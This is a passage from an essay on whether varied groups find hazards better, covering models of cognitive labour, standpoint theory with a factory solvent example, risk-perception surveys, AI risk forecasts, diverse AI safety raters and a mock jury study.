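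A community can spread its efforts across hazards without having varied members. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, point out that Kitcher and Strevens assume that all scientists choose among projects in essentially the same way. Six similar toxicologists could therefore divide six known poisons between them. But this works only if researchers get credit for work on a neglected danger, which they may not if funders and journal editors share the field's view of what is important. The scientists in Kitcher's model also know what their options are and how likely each is to succeed, so they can move to a danger that is known but neglected, but not to one that nobody has thought of.

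### Mavericks and followers

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) drops the assumption that scientists can see all their options. In its simulation, scientists move over a 101-by-101 grid. Each square represents an approach to a research topic, and its height represents the importance of what that approach would reveal. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills, and scientists learn the heights by exploring.

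The simulation had three types of scientist. Controls ignored everyone else and tried to climb, followers preferred squares that others had already visited, and mavericks avoided those squares. Mavericks did far better than followers. Weisberg and Muldoon found that adding ten mavericks to 100 followers raised the explored share of the hills from 7% to 15%, and they argued that part of the gain came from mavericks leading followers to better ground. Since unconventional work is probably more expensive, they suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks. They warned that the model was highly idealised and that it was too early to draw quantitative conclusions from it.

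Alexander and colleagues examined the original program and found errors in two of the three search rules. Controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. A follower on flat ground was supposed to return to a visited square only if that square was higher, but the program also allowed a square of equal height. An isolated follower therefore moved back and forth between the same two squares indefinitely. The table shows how often groups of ten found both peaks, and the average number of steps when they did.

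| Ten scientists of one type | Weisberg and Muldoon | Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95%, 6,075 steps | 100%, 107 steps |
| Followers | 0% | 79%, 123 steps |
| Mavericks | 99%, 80 steps | 75%, 121 steps |

Alexander and colleagues then counted the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the hills, and when fifty mavericks joined them, the followers' share fell slightly to 21%. The mixed group's improvement therefore came entirely from the mavericks' own discoveries. A uniform group could also do very well. When all 100 members steered away from their nearest neighbours, the group typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for 100 mavericks.

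They conclude only that this model fails to show the benefits of diversity, not that diversity is useless. When they tried more complicated landscapes, whether scientists gained by copying one another's discoveries depended on the landscape's shape, which real researchers seldom know. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributes the original results to implausible modelling choices and offers another landscape model in which a mix of explorers and followers helps, with one restriction. The benefit of mixing them therefore depends on details of the model.

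The corrected results give no reason to expect that a few unconventional researchers will make a conventional field more adventurous in choosing which hazards to study. These researchers may still find dangers themselves, which is reason enough to fund them. But Alexander and colleagues note that if an early visitor misjudges a square, mavericks may avoid it for a very long time. A field made up only of mavericks could therefore neglect dangers that earlier researchers examined and wrongly dismissed, so someone also needs to go back to those.

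### Giving up too early

Researchers who start with different opinions may lose that variety by sharing results. Zollman (2007) studied this with a model from economics. In a typical version, clinicians choose between an old drug with a known cure rate and a new one whose rate is uncertain. They prescribe whichever they think is better, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with.

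Suppose the old drug cures 50% of patients and the new one 60%. A clinician who tries the new drug on ten patients has about a one in six chance of seeing four or fewer recover, and may then go back to the old drug. If a colleague who is also trying the new drug hears of these results, she may give it up too, and once nobody prescribes it, nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the colleague doesn't hear of the results, she carries on, and her own results may later persuade the others to try the new drug again. Zollman found that in some contexts a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, although it then takes longer to reach the right answer.

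Zollman (2009) uses the history of peptic ulcer disease to illustrate the need for such variety. The hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers was much older than the work that won Barry Marshall and Robin Warren the 2005 Nobel Prize. In the model, strong initial opinions can maintain variety, as limited communication can, because stubborn researchers keep testing an option after a few bad results. But according to a passage quoted in the online glossary entry *transient diversity*, combining the two is worse than using either alone, because the disagreement then lasts too long.

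In the preprint *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) varied the model's settings and found that the benefit of limiting communication often disappeared. They called less communication "a robustly poor recommendation". According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), a blog post on this research, they found this benefit only in hard problems, where it is difficult to tell which option is better.

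Rare catastrophes are hard problems in this sense, so Zollman's warning may apply to them even if it doesn't apply to most science. If a few early studies found little sign of a danger, every funder might stop supporting research on it, and then nobody would do the work that might change that conclusion. Secrecy would be a poor remedy, though, since people need to hear quickly about a danger that turns out to be real. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that whatever keeps a community diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory. It seems safer to publish everything and have several funders who decide separately, so that one discouraging result doesn't end all the work. The analogy with the clinicians is also loose, because they get a result from every patient and there are no results to learn from when a catastrophe has never happened.

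These models describe differences in method and opinion, but most leave out demographic diversity. In *Landscapes and Bandits*, Huang combines the landscape and two-drug models to study both kinds of diversity together. She finds that demographic diversity helps most when group members search in similar ways, and less as their methods become more varied. If this holds outside the model, a panel of specialists with the same training has more to gain from demographic diversity than a panel that already uses many methods.

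## Does standpoint theory say that marginalised people see dangers better?

Standpoint theorists make the narrower claim that people with little power are often better placed to notice certain things, above all how the system that disadvantages them works, and that it takes effort to turn what they notice into reliable understanding. This claim covers some dangers, because people with little power often do the most dangerous work or live nearest to it, but it does not cover a design fault that only shows up in a calculation.

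### From Marx to Wylie

Standpoint theory began with ideas about class. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces it to Hegel's account of master and slave, from which later readers concluded that oppression is easier to understand from the position of the oppressed. Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels, and later the Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács, applied this to capitalism. As Tilton and Toole summarise their view in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, workers are better placed than owners to know that the owners exploit them, and how.

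Feminist scholars later pointed out that this analysis left out the care, cleaning and childbearing that make other work possible. In 1983 the political theorist Nancy Hartsock argued that women were better placed than men to see that male dominance is not natural, because they faced penalties for stepping out of their role. Men could more easily accept explanations that favoured them.

But women's lives differ by race and class. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white households as "outsiders within", who saw the family at close range without belonging to it. The philosopher Sandra Harding advised researchers to begin from the lives of marginalised people, because those lives raise questions that others would not ask. The philosopher Alison Wylie distinguished a social location, which everyone has, from a standpoint, which requires critical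 awareness of how power affects what people know.

### What the theory claims

Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, sets out the theory as a group of theses:

- The *situated knowledge thesis* is that social position shapes and limits what a person knows.
- The *epistemic advantage thesis*, also called the inversion thesis, is that some marginalised positions make certain truths easier to learn.
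- The *achievement thesis* is that people win a standpoint through shared critical reflection and do not get it automatically with a social position.

The Internet Encyclopedia illustrates situated knowledge with an example from Terri Elliot. One person approaching a building sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a stack of stairs and no ramp, and so has an advantage in noticing the barrier. In Toole's view, a standpoint requires understanding a problem as well as noticing it, such as understanding how sexism at work affects whose reports colleagues believe or how they approach a design problem. Toole compares reaching a standpoint to training for a profession, and thinks people outside the marginalised group can do it too.

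None of this implies that marginalised people automatically know better. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, calls that claim the automatic privilege thesis and says that standpoint theorists widely reject it. The thesis doesn't explain how marginalisation would produce knowledge, or why some marginalised people sincerely believe the ideology that keeps them down.

Standpoint theorists disagree about which subjects the advantage covers. Some early claims included the natural world as well as society. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024), a blog post on methods of inquiry, limits the advantage to how oppression works, such as its causes and how to resist it. On this reading, the thesis may imply that workers know better why nobody has measured a solvent in the part of the plant where the lowest-paid people work, but it does not imply that they know better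 whether the solvent is toxic.

### Testing the argument in a factory

Suppose a factory cleans metal parts in a tank of solvent. An air monitor on the wall of the main hall always reads below the legal limit. At night, cleaners climb into the drained tank to scrape out the sludge, and they switch off the extractor fan because it makes the tank unbearably cold. Several of them get dizzy. The managers work days and don't know about the fan or the dizziness.

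The usual argument for an epistemic advantage has four premises: marginalised people have more relevant experience, a stronger motive to understand the system, a need to know both the dominant view and their own, and access to others in the same position.

The cleaners have more relevant experience. They know that the fan is off, how long the job takes and who came out unsteady, while the managers know only the reading on the wall. But the cleaners learn more from this experience about their exposure than about its effects. They will notice dizziness within minutes. If the solvent also causes a cancer that appears twenty years later, when half of them have moved away, an epidemiologist with the payroll records has a better chance of finding it.

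Motive is less clear-cut, because whether the premise holds depends on pay, job security and the law. A cleaner who feels ill wants to know why, whereas a manager who finds out may have to pay for a new fan. But if the night shift pays extra and the plant might close, a cleaner may prefer to believe that the dizziness comes from tiredness. A manager may also fear a lawsuit enough to investigate.

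Standpoint theorists call the need to know both views "double vision". The Internet Encyclopedia's example is New Zealand, where Māori had to learn English to survive colonisation but the colonisers did not have to learn Māori. In the factory, the cleaners know both the written procedure, in which the fan stays on, and what really happens. But they have to learn only enough about the managers' world to keep their jobs. That includes which complaints annoy the foreman, but probably not what is in the supplier's toxicology file.

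Being able to talk to others in the same position may matter most for finding hazards. A cleaner who feels dizzy may blame a bad night, but six who compare notes may realise that it happens only in the tank. Agency workers who change every month, or who don't share a language, may lose this advantage because they never compare notes. And if all six are repeating one person's theory that they caught a bug from the canteen, their agreement is correlated error and adds no evidence.

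Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppression also gives people an affective advantage, one that comes through emotions. A cleaner's dread of the tank might be an early warning, but people also dread harmless things.

### A contingent advantage, with costs

The philosopher Lidal Dror accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but argues that this tendency is contingent. They usually have more relevant experience and stronger motives to understand it, but other people can in principle learn the same things. Dror allows an exception where the truth of a claim depends on what an experience is like. If Dror is right, the managers can't blame their ignorance on their position, since they could have visited at night.

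Marginalisation can also make it harder to see one's situation clearly. Dror (2021) argues in *Oppression, False Consciousness, and Emancipation* that oppressive systems last partly because of their ideological hold over people, which can distort how the oppressed see their situation even if they have other advantages. Toole, citing Dror's later work, adds that marginalised people may have motives not to understand their situation. Oppression may also deprive them of education. The cleaners may have heard for years that only weak people complain, and if they know no chemistry, they may blame the sludge for harm caused by the vapour.

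According to Cardiff University's post, an investigator who knows only people's social position should seek evidence from the oppressed, because they are more likely to have the relevant experience, incentives and contacts. But social position is only a proxy for these, and the investigator should give more weight to direct information about them when it is available. An engineer who has spent a week inside a tank may know more about it than a cleaner who started yesterday. People can also have local knowledge without being oppressed. Cumbrian sheep farmers, for example, knew things about their own hills that government scientists did not.

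### How being ignored could help

Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, explains the advantage without appealing to any special experience. Wu adapts Zollman's model of clinicians choosing between two drugs. Option A, like the old drug, succeeds half the time, and option B is slightly better. Each person starts with a random degree of confidence in B and revises it after every round of results using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For example, someone might be 70% confident that B succeeds 60% of the time and 30% confident that it succeeds 40% of the time. After seeing B succeed once, that person would be 78% confident in the higher rate.

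In Wu's version, a dominant group ignores the marginalised group's results, while the marginalised group uses everyone's. Wu ran the model 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of three to eighteen people. The marginalised group always reached the truth more often than the dominant group. It also reached the truth faster and chose the better option more often along the way.

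The marginalised group did better partly because it had more information. But it also usually did better than a community in which everyone listened to everyone, whose members had just as much information. As in Zollman's model, a community that shares everything may give up on the better option too early. In Wu's version, the dominant group hears less of any early bad news, so its members are slower to give up on B, and the marginalised group learns from their further tests. The dominant group found the truth less often than it would have if it had listened, and the community as a whole found it less often and more slowly.

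In another version, people communicated mostly within their own group. The marginalised group still reached the truth more often, even when its members had fewer contacts than the dominant group's members, but with fewer contacts it was no longer faster. When the dominant group gave the marginalised group's results less weight without ignoring them, both groups ended up with the same beliefs, and the marginalised group reached them sooner.

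The model rests on several assumptions:

- Both groups face the same question, and the same answer is right for both.
- The marginalised group has access to the dominant group's results.
- Everyone reports results accurately and tries the option that seems better.
- There are only two groups, and nobody belongs to both.
- Results arrive in every round, and testing one option reveals nothing about the other.
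- The groups differ only in whose results they use, so neither has worse education or a stronger ideology.

In a factory, managers may well keep the monitoring data to themselves. Wu accepts that a marginalised group without access to the dominant group's evidence may learn less well, especially if it is small. If the managers collect the cleaners' reports but share nothing in return, the managers have the advantage in Wu's model. Like Zollman's model, it also requires regular results, so it is of limited use for catastrophes that have never happened.

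Wu presents the model as one way an advantage could arise and does not claim that every real case works this way. In Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Zollman discusses how hard it is to tell when a network model applies to a particular social system. Wu also warns against ignoring people in order to make them better informed, because this wrongs them and leaves the community worse off.

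### Whose view is the group's view?

Managers who decide to take the cleaners' view seriously have to find out what it is. On the traditional account, members of a group achieve a standpoint through critical reflection. Liam Kofi Bright objects that educated people will then decide in advance what counts as an achievement, so the group's standpoint will be whatever academics already believe. In *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology* (2024), which draws on W. E. B. Du Bois, Bright treats a group's standpoint as the view that would win a majority vote among all the marginalised people affected, and he defends deferring to that view.

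Bright supports this with Condorcet's Jury Theorem. If voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The majority of a group of 101 cleaners is right about 98% of the time if each cleaner is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Bright argues that real situations of oppression often meet the conditions for a reliable majority. Dror's point about ideology is a reason to doubt this, because a widespread false belief can make most voters more likely to be wrong than right and make their errors correlated.

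Defenders of the achievement thesis object that a vote records what people believe, whereas a standpoint should also explain how social conditions led them to believe it. Most of the cleaners might sincerely blame the dizziness on tiredness and vote to do nothing. A majority vote, like averaging, can also hide a hazard that only a few people have noticed, so the managers should ask every cleaner to list dangers before the vote.

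### Should outsiders defer?

Epistemic deference means adopting another person's judgement because of who that person is. *Epistemic Solidarity and Deference* (2024), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that solidarity with oppressed groups may require it in certain contexts. The post cites an advocate for autistic people who said that anyone acting on behalf of a population must defer to the leadership of those directly affected. The advocate added that nobody should set policy about such communities without consulting them. This second demand is much weaker, since policymakers can consult a community and still disagree with it.

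Tilton thinks that many calls for deference rest on what she calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. According to this thesis, socially dominant people can never escape serious ignorance about forms of oppression they don't suffer. It follows from two premises:

1. Only people in a marginalised position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know.

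Tilton finds support in the literature both for and against the view that a person must be marginalised to achieve a standpoint. Collins described Black women's angle of vision as unavailable to others, for example, while Harding explicitly denied the requirement. Tilton also rejects it, arguing that men can achieve feminist standpoints if they put in the work. Otherwise, she says, the theory gives dominant people an excuse for ignorance and silence. For example, a manager could justify not looking inside the tank by saying that he could never understand what it is like in there.

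Tilton and Toole distinguish practical deference from pure deference. Most people's deference to climate scientists is practical, because they lack the time to learn what the scientists know. Pure deference makes sense only when someone could not discover the truth for themselves even in principle. The managers can measure the vapour in the tank by hanging a monitor there, so pure deference to the cleaners does not make sense. But practical deference would be sensible until the managers have a reading, and they should close the tank on the cleaners' word. Tilton and Toole favour including marginalised people over deferring to them, partly because people who habitually defer never learn to probe evidence and ask critical questions.

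Even where deference is reasonable, people may defer to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò recalls a conversation with a woman who assumed that he had insight from experience she lacked. He is Black, but he was also a tenure-track professor. He objects less to the core ideas of standpoint theory than to how people apply them. In *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap*, Berkowitz (2020) summarises the argument that members of an elite who speak for poor or excluded people of the same race do more to maintain elitism than to change it. A factory board would make this mistake if it appointed a former cleaner who had spent fifteen years at head office and then accepted whatever she said about the tank. She could help more by introducing the board to the people who now work the night shift.

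### Two different hazard panels

Jeong distinguishes the argument for mixing perspectives from the argument for privileging a better-placed one. A group following the first would recruit members whose perspectives complement one another, while a group following the second would recruit more people who have the better-placed perspective.

Jeong argues that the advantage thesis differs from the argument for diversity only if it means that marginalised people are strictly better inquirers, at least on the subject in question and under the right conditions. If a cleaner tells a panel of engineers one fact they didn't know, that supports diversity but does not show that cleaners are better at finding hazards. Jeong also sees a political difference. The argument for diversity assumes that everyone has something useful to offer, while the advantage thesis reverses the usual ranking. *Standpoints,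 Knowledge, and Power* applies this reversal to government by proposing a "standpoint epistocracy", a form of rule by the knowledgeable in which the rulers would come largely from the least privileged classes.

Suppose the factory wants a hazard panel of four. Of the plant's hazards, 60% arise in daily work, like the vapour in the tank, and 40% are slow or hidden, like a carcinogen or a weak weld. A cleaner notices 80% of the daily hazards and 10% of the hidden ones. An engineer notices 30% of the daily hazards and 60% of the hidden ones. If their misses are independent and the panel acts on every warning, the results are as follows (the numbers are invented):

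| Panel | Daily hazards missed | Hidden hazards missed | All hazards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cleaners | 0.2% | 66% | 26% |
| Four engineers | 24% | 2.6% | 15% |
| Two cleaners and two engineers | 2.0% | 13% | 6.4% |

A panel of four cleaners is the right choice for finding hazards in daily work, as the advantage argument implies, but the mixed panel is much better if the job covers the whole plant.

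Even for daily hazards, the all-cleaner panel's lead depends on its members missing different ones. Suppose the cleaners have all grown so used to 5% of the daily hazards that none of them notices these, although each still notices 80% overall. Four cleaners would then miss about 5.1% of the daily hazards, and the mixed panel about 3.6%. The cleaners would still be the best individual judges of daily hazards, but replacing two of them with engineers who each notice fewer of these hazards would improve the panel.

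A panel looking for unknown hazards can't tell in advance which kind it will face, which is a reason to choose members with different backgrounds. The panel can still use the advantage argument to decide whom to include. Adding a historian to four engineers would make the panel more varied, but it will probably still miss the vapour if nobody on it has worked in the tank.

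## Do people with different backgrounds judge risks differently?

The argument for diversifying a panel assumes that people of different backgrounds bring different information or methods. Researchers have mostly tested a weaker claim, by asking large numbers of people how dangerous various things are. The answers differ by gender, race, politics and profession. But because the interviewer names the hazards, these surveys can show who dismisses a hazard or gives it little weight, but not who would have thought of it unprompted.

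### The white male effect

In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz analysed a telephone survey of 1,512 English-speaking people in the United States. Respondents rated the health risk to the American public from 25 hazards, including nuclear waste, cigarettes and medical X-rays, on a scale from 1 (almost no risk) to 4 (high risk). White men's ratings averaged about 2.8, while the averages for white women, nonwhite men and nonwhite women were between 3.1 and 3.3. White men's ratings were significantly lower than white women's for all 25 hazards, and significantly lower than nonwhite men's for 20. Nonwhite men's and women's ratings differed significantly only for stress.

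This pattern became known as the white male effect. It counts against the idea that women worry more for biological reasons, since biological differences between the sexes should apply to nonwhite people too. Ignorance of science is also a poor explanation. Flynn and colleagues cite a study in which female physical scientists rated nuclear risks higher than male ones did.

Some white men rated risks as high as anyone else. To find out who produced the effect, Flynn and colleagues set aside the lowest-scoring white men one at a time until the average of the rest matched everybody else's. They had to remove 246 men, or 40% of the white men in the sample. Later papers often attribute the effect to a distinct minority, and *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, a follow-up from 2000, puts it at 30% of white men. But removing the lowest scorers from any group with a low average will eventually raise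 the average of the rest to match everyone else's, so the procedure doesn't show that these men are a separate type. Another 124 people, most of them white women, scored in the same range.

The effect itself also appeared in a survey with more nonwhite respondents. Flynn and colleagues had only 214. Satterfield, Mertz and Slovic (2004), in *Discrimination, Vulnerability, and Justice in the Face of Risk*, used a 1997–98 survey that deliberately included more, 520 out of 1,192. White men again gave the lowest risk ratings for nearly all of the 19 hazards. This time nonwhite women also rated 11 hazards higher than white women did, or 8 under a stricter statistical test.

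### Trust, vulnerability or worldview?

The 246 men in the first survey were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents, and they trusted institutions more. 63% of them trusted the experts who build, run and regulate nuclear plants, compared with 40% of the others. Half of them opposed letting local residents close a badly run plant, but only a quarter of the others did. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less risk because they create, manage and benefit from so much of it, but said that their data could not fully test this. The effect hardly shrank when they controlled for income, education, politics and several other factors.

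Satterfield and colleagues tested whether people who feel vulnerable see more danger. They asked respondents about their health, medical care and control over health risks, and whether they often felt discriminated against. About half of nonwhite respondents said they did, compared with 18% of white men. They also asked whether minority communities get more than their share of pollution. People who felt vulnerable and agreed that pollution was unfairly distributed rated every hazard higher.

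These attitudes explained much of the racial difference but little of the gender difference. When the analysis included the attitudes, the standardised coefficient for race, which measures how strongly race predicts the ratings, fell from 0.22 to 0.10, while the coefficient for gender fell only from 0.28 to 0.24. White men who scored high on both sets of questions rated risks much as everyone else did, but there were only 34 of them.

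*Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) proposes a different explanation, that people credit or dismiss claims of danger in ways that protect the groups and roles they identify with. For example, a man whose standing depends on his authority in industry would have a reason to doubt that industry is poisoning people. This protective reasoning is an example of cultural cognition, the tendency of people's values to shape what they believe about facts such as the size of a risk.

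They measured worldviews on two scales. One ran from egalitarian to hierarchical, and the other from solidarist (putting collective needs first) to individualist. An earlier draft, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2005), in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*, gives the average concern about nuclear power, global warming and pollution among 1,844 respondents, again on a scale from 1 to 4:

| | Hierarchical individualists | Hierarchical solidarists | Egalitarian individualists | Egalitarian solidarists |
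|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 2.61 | 2.80 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| White women | 2.90 | 3.07 | 3.28 | 3.35 |
| Black men | 3.21 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 3.38 |
| Black women | 3.31 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.34 |

Outlook matters a great deal among white men. The most and least concerned of them differ by 0.62 points, about twice the overall gap between white men and white women. When Kahan and colleagues accounted separately for white men with hierarchical views, neither gender nor race significantly predicted concern. They concluded that these men were responsible for the whole effect.

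That conclusion is stronger than the table supports. Hierarchical men made up 68% of the white men in the sample, so excluding them removes most of the group whose behaviour needs explaining. White men were also significantly less concerned than white women in three of the four columns, and the difference disappeared only among egalitarian solidarists. Among Black respondents, worldview made almost no difference. The few who were hierarchical individualists were about as worried as the rest, which fits the vulnerability account better. When the draft appeared, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2005) was sympathetic to the general argument but had concerns about how the researchers collected and analysed the data.

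Unlike the other accounts, the worldview account predicts that the same men should worry more than others about different hazards, because it holds that people dismiss dangers to protect their roles. Kahan's post for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, reports new data in which they did worry more when an activity or a proposed regulation threatened their way of life. Research on AI gives some indirect support. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that more conservative Americans saw more risk in driverless cars and in medical diagnosis by AI, whereas they usually see less risk in environmental hazards.

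A panel that wants a different view of a chemical plant might therefore get one from an egalitarian white man but not from a woman who shares the managers' outlook. Part of the apparent effect of demographic diversity is an effect of viewpoint diversity. Race and gender are still useful as rough guides to outlook, since 49% of the white men were hierarchical individualists, compared with 8% of the Black men.

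### Who is right?

None of this shows whether white men underestimate risks or other people overestimate them. Flynn and colleagues found that white men were less likely than everyone else to call cigarettes or computer screens a high risk, which presumably made their ratings less accurate for cigarettes but more accurate for screens. A person who gives higher ratings to everything will take more real dangers seriously and also raise more false alarms. To learn who judges better, researchers would have to compare the ratings for each hazard with the deaths or illnesses it causes, and a scale from "slight" to "high" doesn't allow that.

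Even with perfect data on deaths, people could reasonably disagree about risks. A risk may seem worse than another that kills as many people if it is involuntary or if its benefits go to somebody else. The psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on all these surveys, told Science News' *Risky Business* that defining risk is "an exercise in power", because the definition determines which remedy looks best.

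Some of the differences may also reflect people's actual surroundings. In the 1992–93 survey, 45% of white respondents and about 65% of nonwhite respondents agreed that there were serious environmental health problems where they lived. Lead poisoning, for example, was much more common among children of colour. People who face the same hazards seem to differ less, which fits the earlier point that social position is only a proxy for experience. Satterfield and colleagues cite research by Michael Greenberg and Dona Schneider, who found no gender difference in neighbourhoods with several hazards. Vital Record, a Texas A&M University publication, describes a survey that asked 150 residents about pollution and other local hazards and found no white male effect. Only about 42 of those residents were white, though, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference.

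### Who worries about AI?

Women are also more wary of AI than men, on average, according to a January 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* based on a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. Caltech, where one of the study's authors works, says that differences in attitudes to risk and in exposure to AI help explain the gap. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier both when their jobs were likely to benefit from it and when it might replace them, so the threat to their own jobs does not fully explain the gap.

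Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, connect such worries with behaviour using British government surveys of 9,172 adults from 2023 and 2024. In these surveys, 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health or the environment, and perceived harm to society predicted use better among women than among men. They reasonably argue against treating men's lower concern as the correct level, but the data give no reason to treat women's level as correct either. Each year's survey also covered different people, so the data can't show that worry kept any particular woman from using AI.

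How much people use AI is also not a reliable guide to how much they worry about it. In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of both men and women said they used ChatGPT, although more men (29%) than women (20%) said they used Google's Gemini.

The gap between specialists and the public is larger. In an earlier Pew study, published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it. Although they shared a profession, the experts also differed by gender, with 63% of the men and only 36% of the women expecting a positive effect.

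Views of risk also differ by country. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in 2025 about the growing use of AI in daily life, half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. A safety team recruited from one country may therefore have an unusual view of how much there is to worry about, and may not realise it.

### Forecasters and specialists

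In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared the forecasts of 80 specialists, mostly in particular risks such as AI or nuclear war, with those of 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events months or a few years ahead. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

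Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group and later in mixed teams, with incentives to persuade one another. Yet the two groups ended almost as far apart on AI as they had begun. Discussion alone may not combine the knowledge of a varied panel, because people can listen to an argument for weeks without finding it convincing. The choice of panel therefore largely determines the answer. An organisation that consulted only superforecasters would be told that the risk was small, and their agreement could come from correlated errors.

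Some of the short-run questions now have answers. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then and specialists 8.6%, so both groups had underestimated progress. Across a wider set of resolved questions, however, the institute found the two groups about equally accurate, and the most accurate short-run forecasters did not have distinctive views about extinction. The results so far give no good reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100, and somebody who foresees rapid progress in mathematics may still be wrong about whether that progress is dangerous.

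### Same data, different politics

People may also differ in how they analyse evidence. The economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau studied an experiment in which 158 researchers, in 71 teams, used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it reduced support.

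The teams had to decide which countries and years to include, how to measure immigration and what to control for. These choices changed the estimates, so teams could get different results without falsifying anything. The study did not assign the researchers their opinions, so it can't prove that politics caused their choices. But if politics did influence them, a discipline whose members all vote the same way would make correlated errors even when every member worked carefully and independently. Adding a team with different politics would at least show how much the answer depends on the analysis. Averaging the teams' results would not necessarily bring the field closer to the truth, which could lie anywhere in the range of estimates or outside it.

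### Raters and testers of AI systems

Companies that build chatbots pay people to judge whether answers are safe, and they often merge several ratings into one verdict. The DICES dataset, which Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google released in 2023, keeps the individual ratings. In one part, more than a hundred Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Another part includes raters from India. Later analyses found differences between demographic groups, particularly groups defined by a combination of traits, such as gender and ethnicity. The differences depended on the topic of the conversation, and a majority verdict would have hidden them. As with the surveys of hazards, though, the raters judged conversations that somebody else had chosen.

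Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind used such differences deliberately in STAR, a 2024 method for red teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Testers get detailed instructions about which rule to attack and which social group to target, so that they don't all try the same few things. People from the targeted group then help judge the results. These raters were more sensitive to harm against their own group than outsiders were. Their extra warnings might reflect knowledge of an insult that outsiders miss, or a lower threshold for calling something harmful. Disagreements go to a third person who reads both raters' reasons, which is a sensible way to tell these explanations apart.

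Singapore's government went further by varying the people who attacked the models. In late 2024 its Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models. The participants found stereotypes both in English and in their own languages. Like DICES and STAR, the exercise did not include a uniform team of the same size for comparison, so nobody knows how many of these faults ordinary testers would have found in the same time. They would fairly clearly have missed some, because a tester who reads only English can't recognise an ethnic slur in a Thai answer.

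## Do mixed groups check claims more carefully in experiments?

Unlike these testing exercises, experiments can compare mixed groups with uniform ones. Researchers randomly assign people to uniform or mixed groups, give every group the same task and compare the results. Experiments can also test the earlier idea that being in a mixed group makes everyone more careful, regardless of what the newcomers contribute.

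### A mock trial in Michigan

For *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) recruited 200 adults in one Michigan county, 121 of them while they were on jury duty. Before deliberations, 26 spare jurors left, and the rest formed 29 six-person juries. Fourteen juries were all white, and fifteen had four white and two Black members. Everyone watched the same 30-minute video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexually assaulting white victims. The prosecution relied mainly on hair and semen that were consistent with the defendant's but did not match definitively.

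Each juror privately recorded a verdict, and the jury then had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Coders watched recordings of the deliberations. They counted how many of 46 major case facts each jury mentioned and how many false statements its members made about the case.

| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of deliberation | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
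| Case facts mentioned | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| False statements | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| False statements that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in length, which became significant only after Sommers adjusted for how evenly the jurors' initial votes were split.

Mixed and homogeneous juries both corrected about two-thirds of their false statements on average, which doesn't support Sommers's claim that mixed juries were more likely to correct inaccuracies. Mixed juries left fewer errors uncorrected because their members made fewer. Those members seem to have taken more care in following the evidence and choosing what to say, but not in catching other people's mistakes.

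Most of the improvement came from the white jurors. On average, those in mixed juries were each the first to raise 5.3 facts and made 0.7 false statements, compared with 4.3 facts and 1.2 false statements for those in all-white juries. The Black jurors averaged 4.7 facts and 0.6 false statements. If the white jurors in mixed juries had raised only 4.3 facts each, their juries would have mentioned about 26.7 facts, barely more than the all-white juries did.

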